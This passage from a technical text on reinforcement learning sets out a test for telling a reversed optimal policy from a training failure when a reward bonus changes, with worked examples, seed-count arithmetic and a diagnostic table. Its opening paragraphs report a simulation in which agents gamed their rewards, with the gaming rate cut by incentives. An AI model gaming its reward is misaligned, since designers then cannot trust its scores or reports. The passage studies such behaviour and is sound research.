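The first result does not rule out a small effect, which 240 runs could easily miss. The second does not show that the models responded to an incentive, since extra resources such as a stronger model or more computing can raise success by themselves. The improvement also came at 4.8 times the cost, so even perfect success gives a better return only if the original success rate is below 1/4.8, or about 21%.

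Su also simulated workloads of 3,000 tasks with 20 random seeds. A full incentive scheme raised the return on resources from 7.09 to 16.67 and reduced the rate of gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%. However, the agent's response to incentives was built into the simulation, so these results do not show whether real agents respond that way.

### Separating a reversed optimum from a training failure

The occupancy inequality gives a test for suboptimal policies that doesn't require solving the MDP. Suppose a designer trains one policy with a bonus of b₁ per unit of a feature and another with a higher bonus b₂. If the feature's total falls from F₁ to F₂, at least one policy is suboptimal, and the two policies' shortfalls from the optimum add up to at least (b₂ − b₁)(F₁ − F₂). If the designer then scores both policies under both rewards, at least one will do worse than the other on the reward it was trained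 to maximise.

For example, suppose training on the act-or-wait problem produces the wrong policy at both bonuses. At a bonus of 5 the agent waits in s and acts twice later, and at 10 it acts in s, so its total use of "act" falls from 1.71 to 1. Swapping the policies would raise the return from 8.55 to 10 at the lower bonus and from 15 to 17.1 at the higher one. The gains of 1.45 and 2.1 add up to 3.55, which is the difference between the bonuses (5) times the drop in use (0.71).

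The test has the same limits as the inequality, so it does not work if an auditor adapts to the change in reward. The scores must include any KL penalty, and the designer needs enough test runs to tell a real fall in the total from sampling error.

Training may have failed even if the total moves as predicted. When Agarwal and colleagues rewarded their coding model for abstaining, it abstained more, as predicted, but probably ended well short of the optimum.

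A reversed action in one state is harder to interpret, because the optimal action may reverse there too. The most direct check is to build a small version of the problem, solve it exactly by value iteration at several values of the reward parameter, and then run the training algorithm on it. If the exact solution is monotone and the trained policy is not, the training algorithm caused the reversal.

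However, a small version may not behave like the full problem. Among Gast and colleagues' random arms whose state moves one place at a time, most with three states were indexable, but few with 50 were. Solving the problem at several sizes is therefore better, because it can show whether reversals appear as the problem grows.

Training should also use several random seeds at each parameter value. Suppose a designer trains three policies before a reward change and three after, and the change has no effect. All three later policies will still score lower than all three earlier ones in one of 20 such experiments on average. With five policies on each side, this happens in only one of 252.

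The following table shows how to interpret the main combinations of results, once the designer has ruled out sampling error.

| total response | response at a state | exact solution of small versions | most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| as predicted | reversed | reversed in the same way | the optimum itself reverses |
| as predicted | reversed | monotone | training error, or a reversal that appears only in larger problems |
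| reversed | any | any | at least one run missed the optimum |
| none | none | both should change | too little exploration or training |

Before treating a reversed action as important, the designer should estimate how much the agent loses by taking it. In the machine example, the designer could start many simulated runs with a very worn machine, try each action at the first step, and follow the optimal policy afterward. This would show a gain of about 0.2 from replacing the machine. If the gain in some state is too small to measure, more seeds may not settle which action is better, but the choice also matters little.
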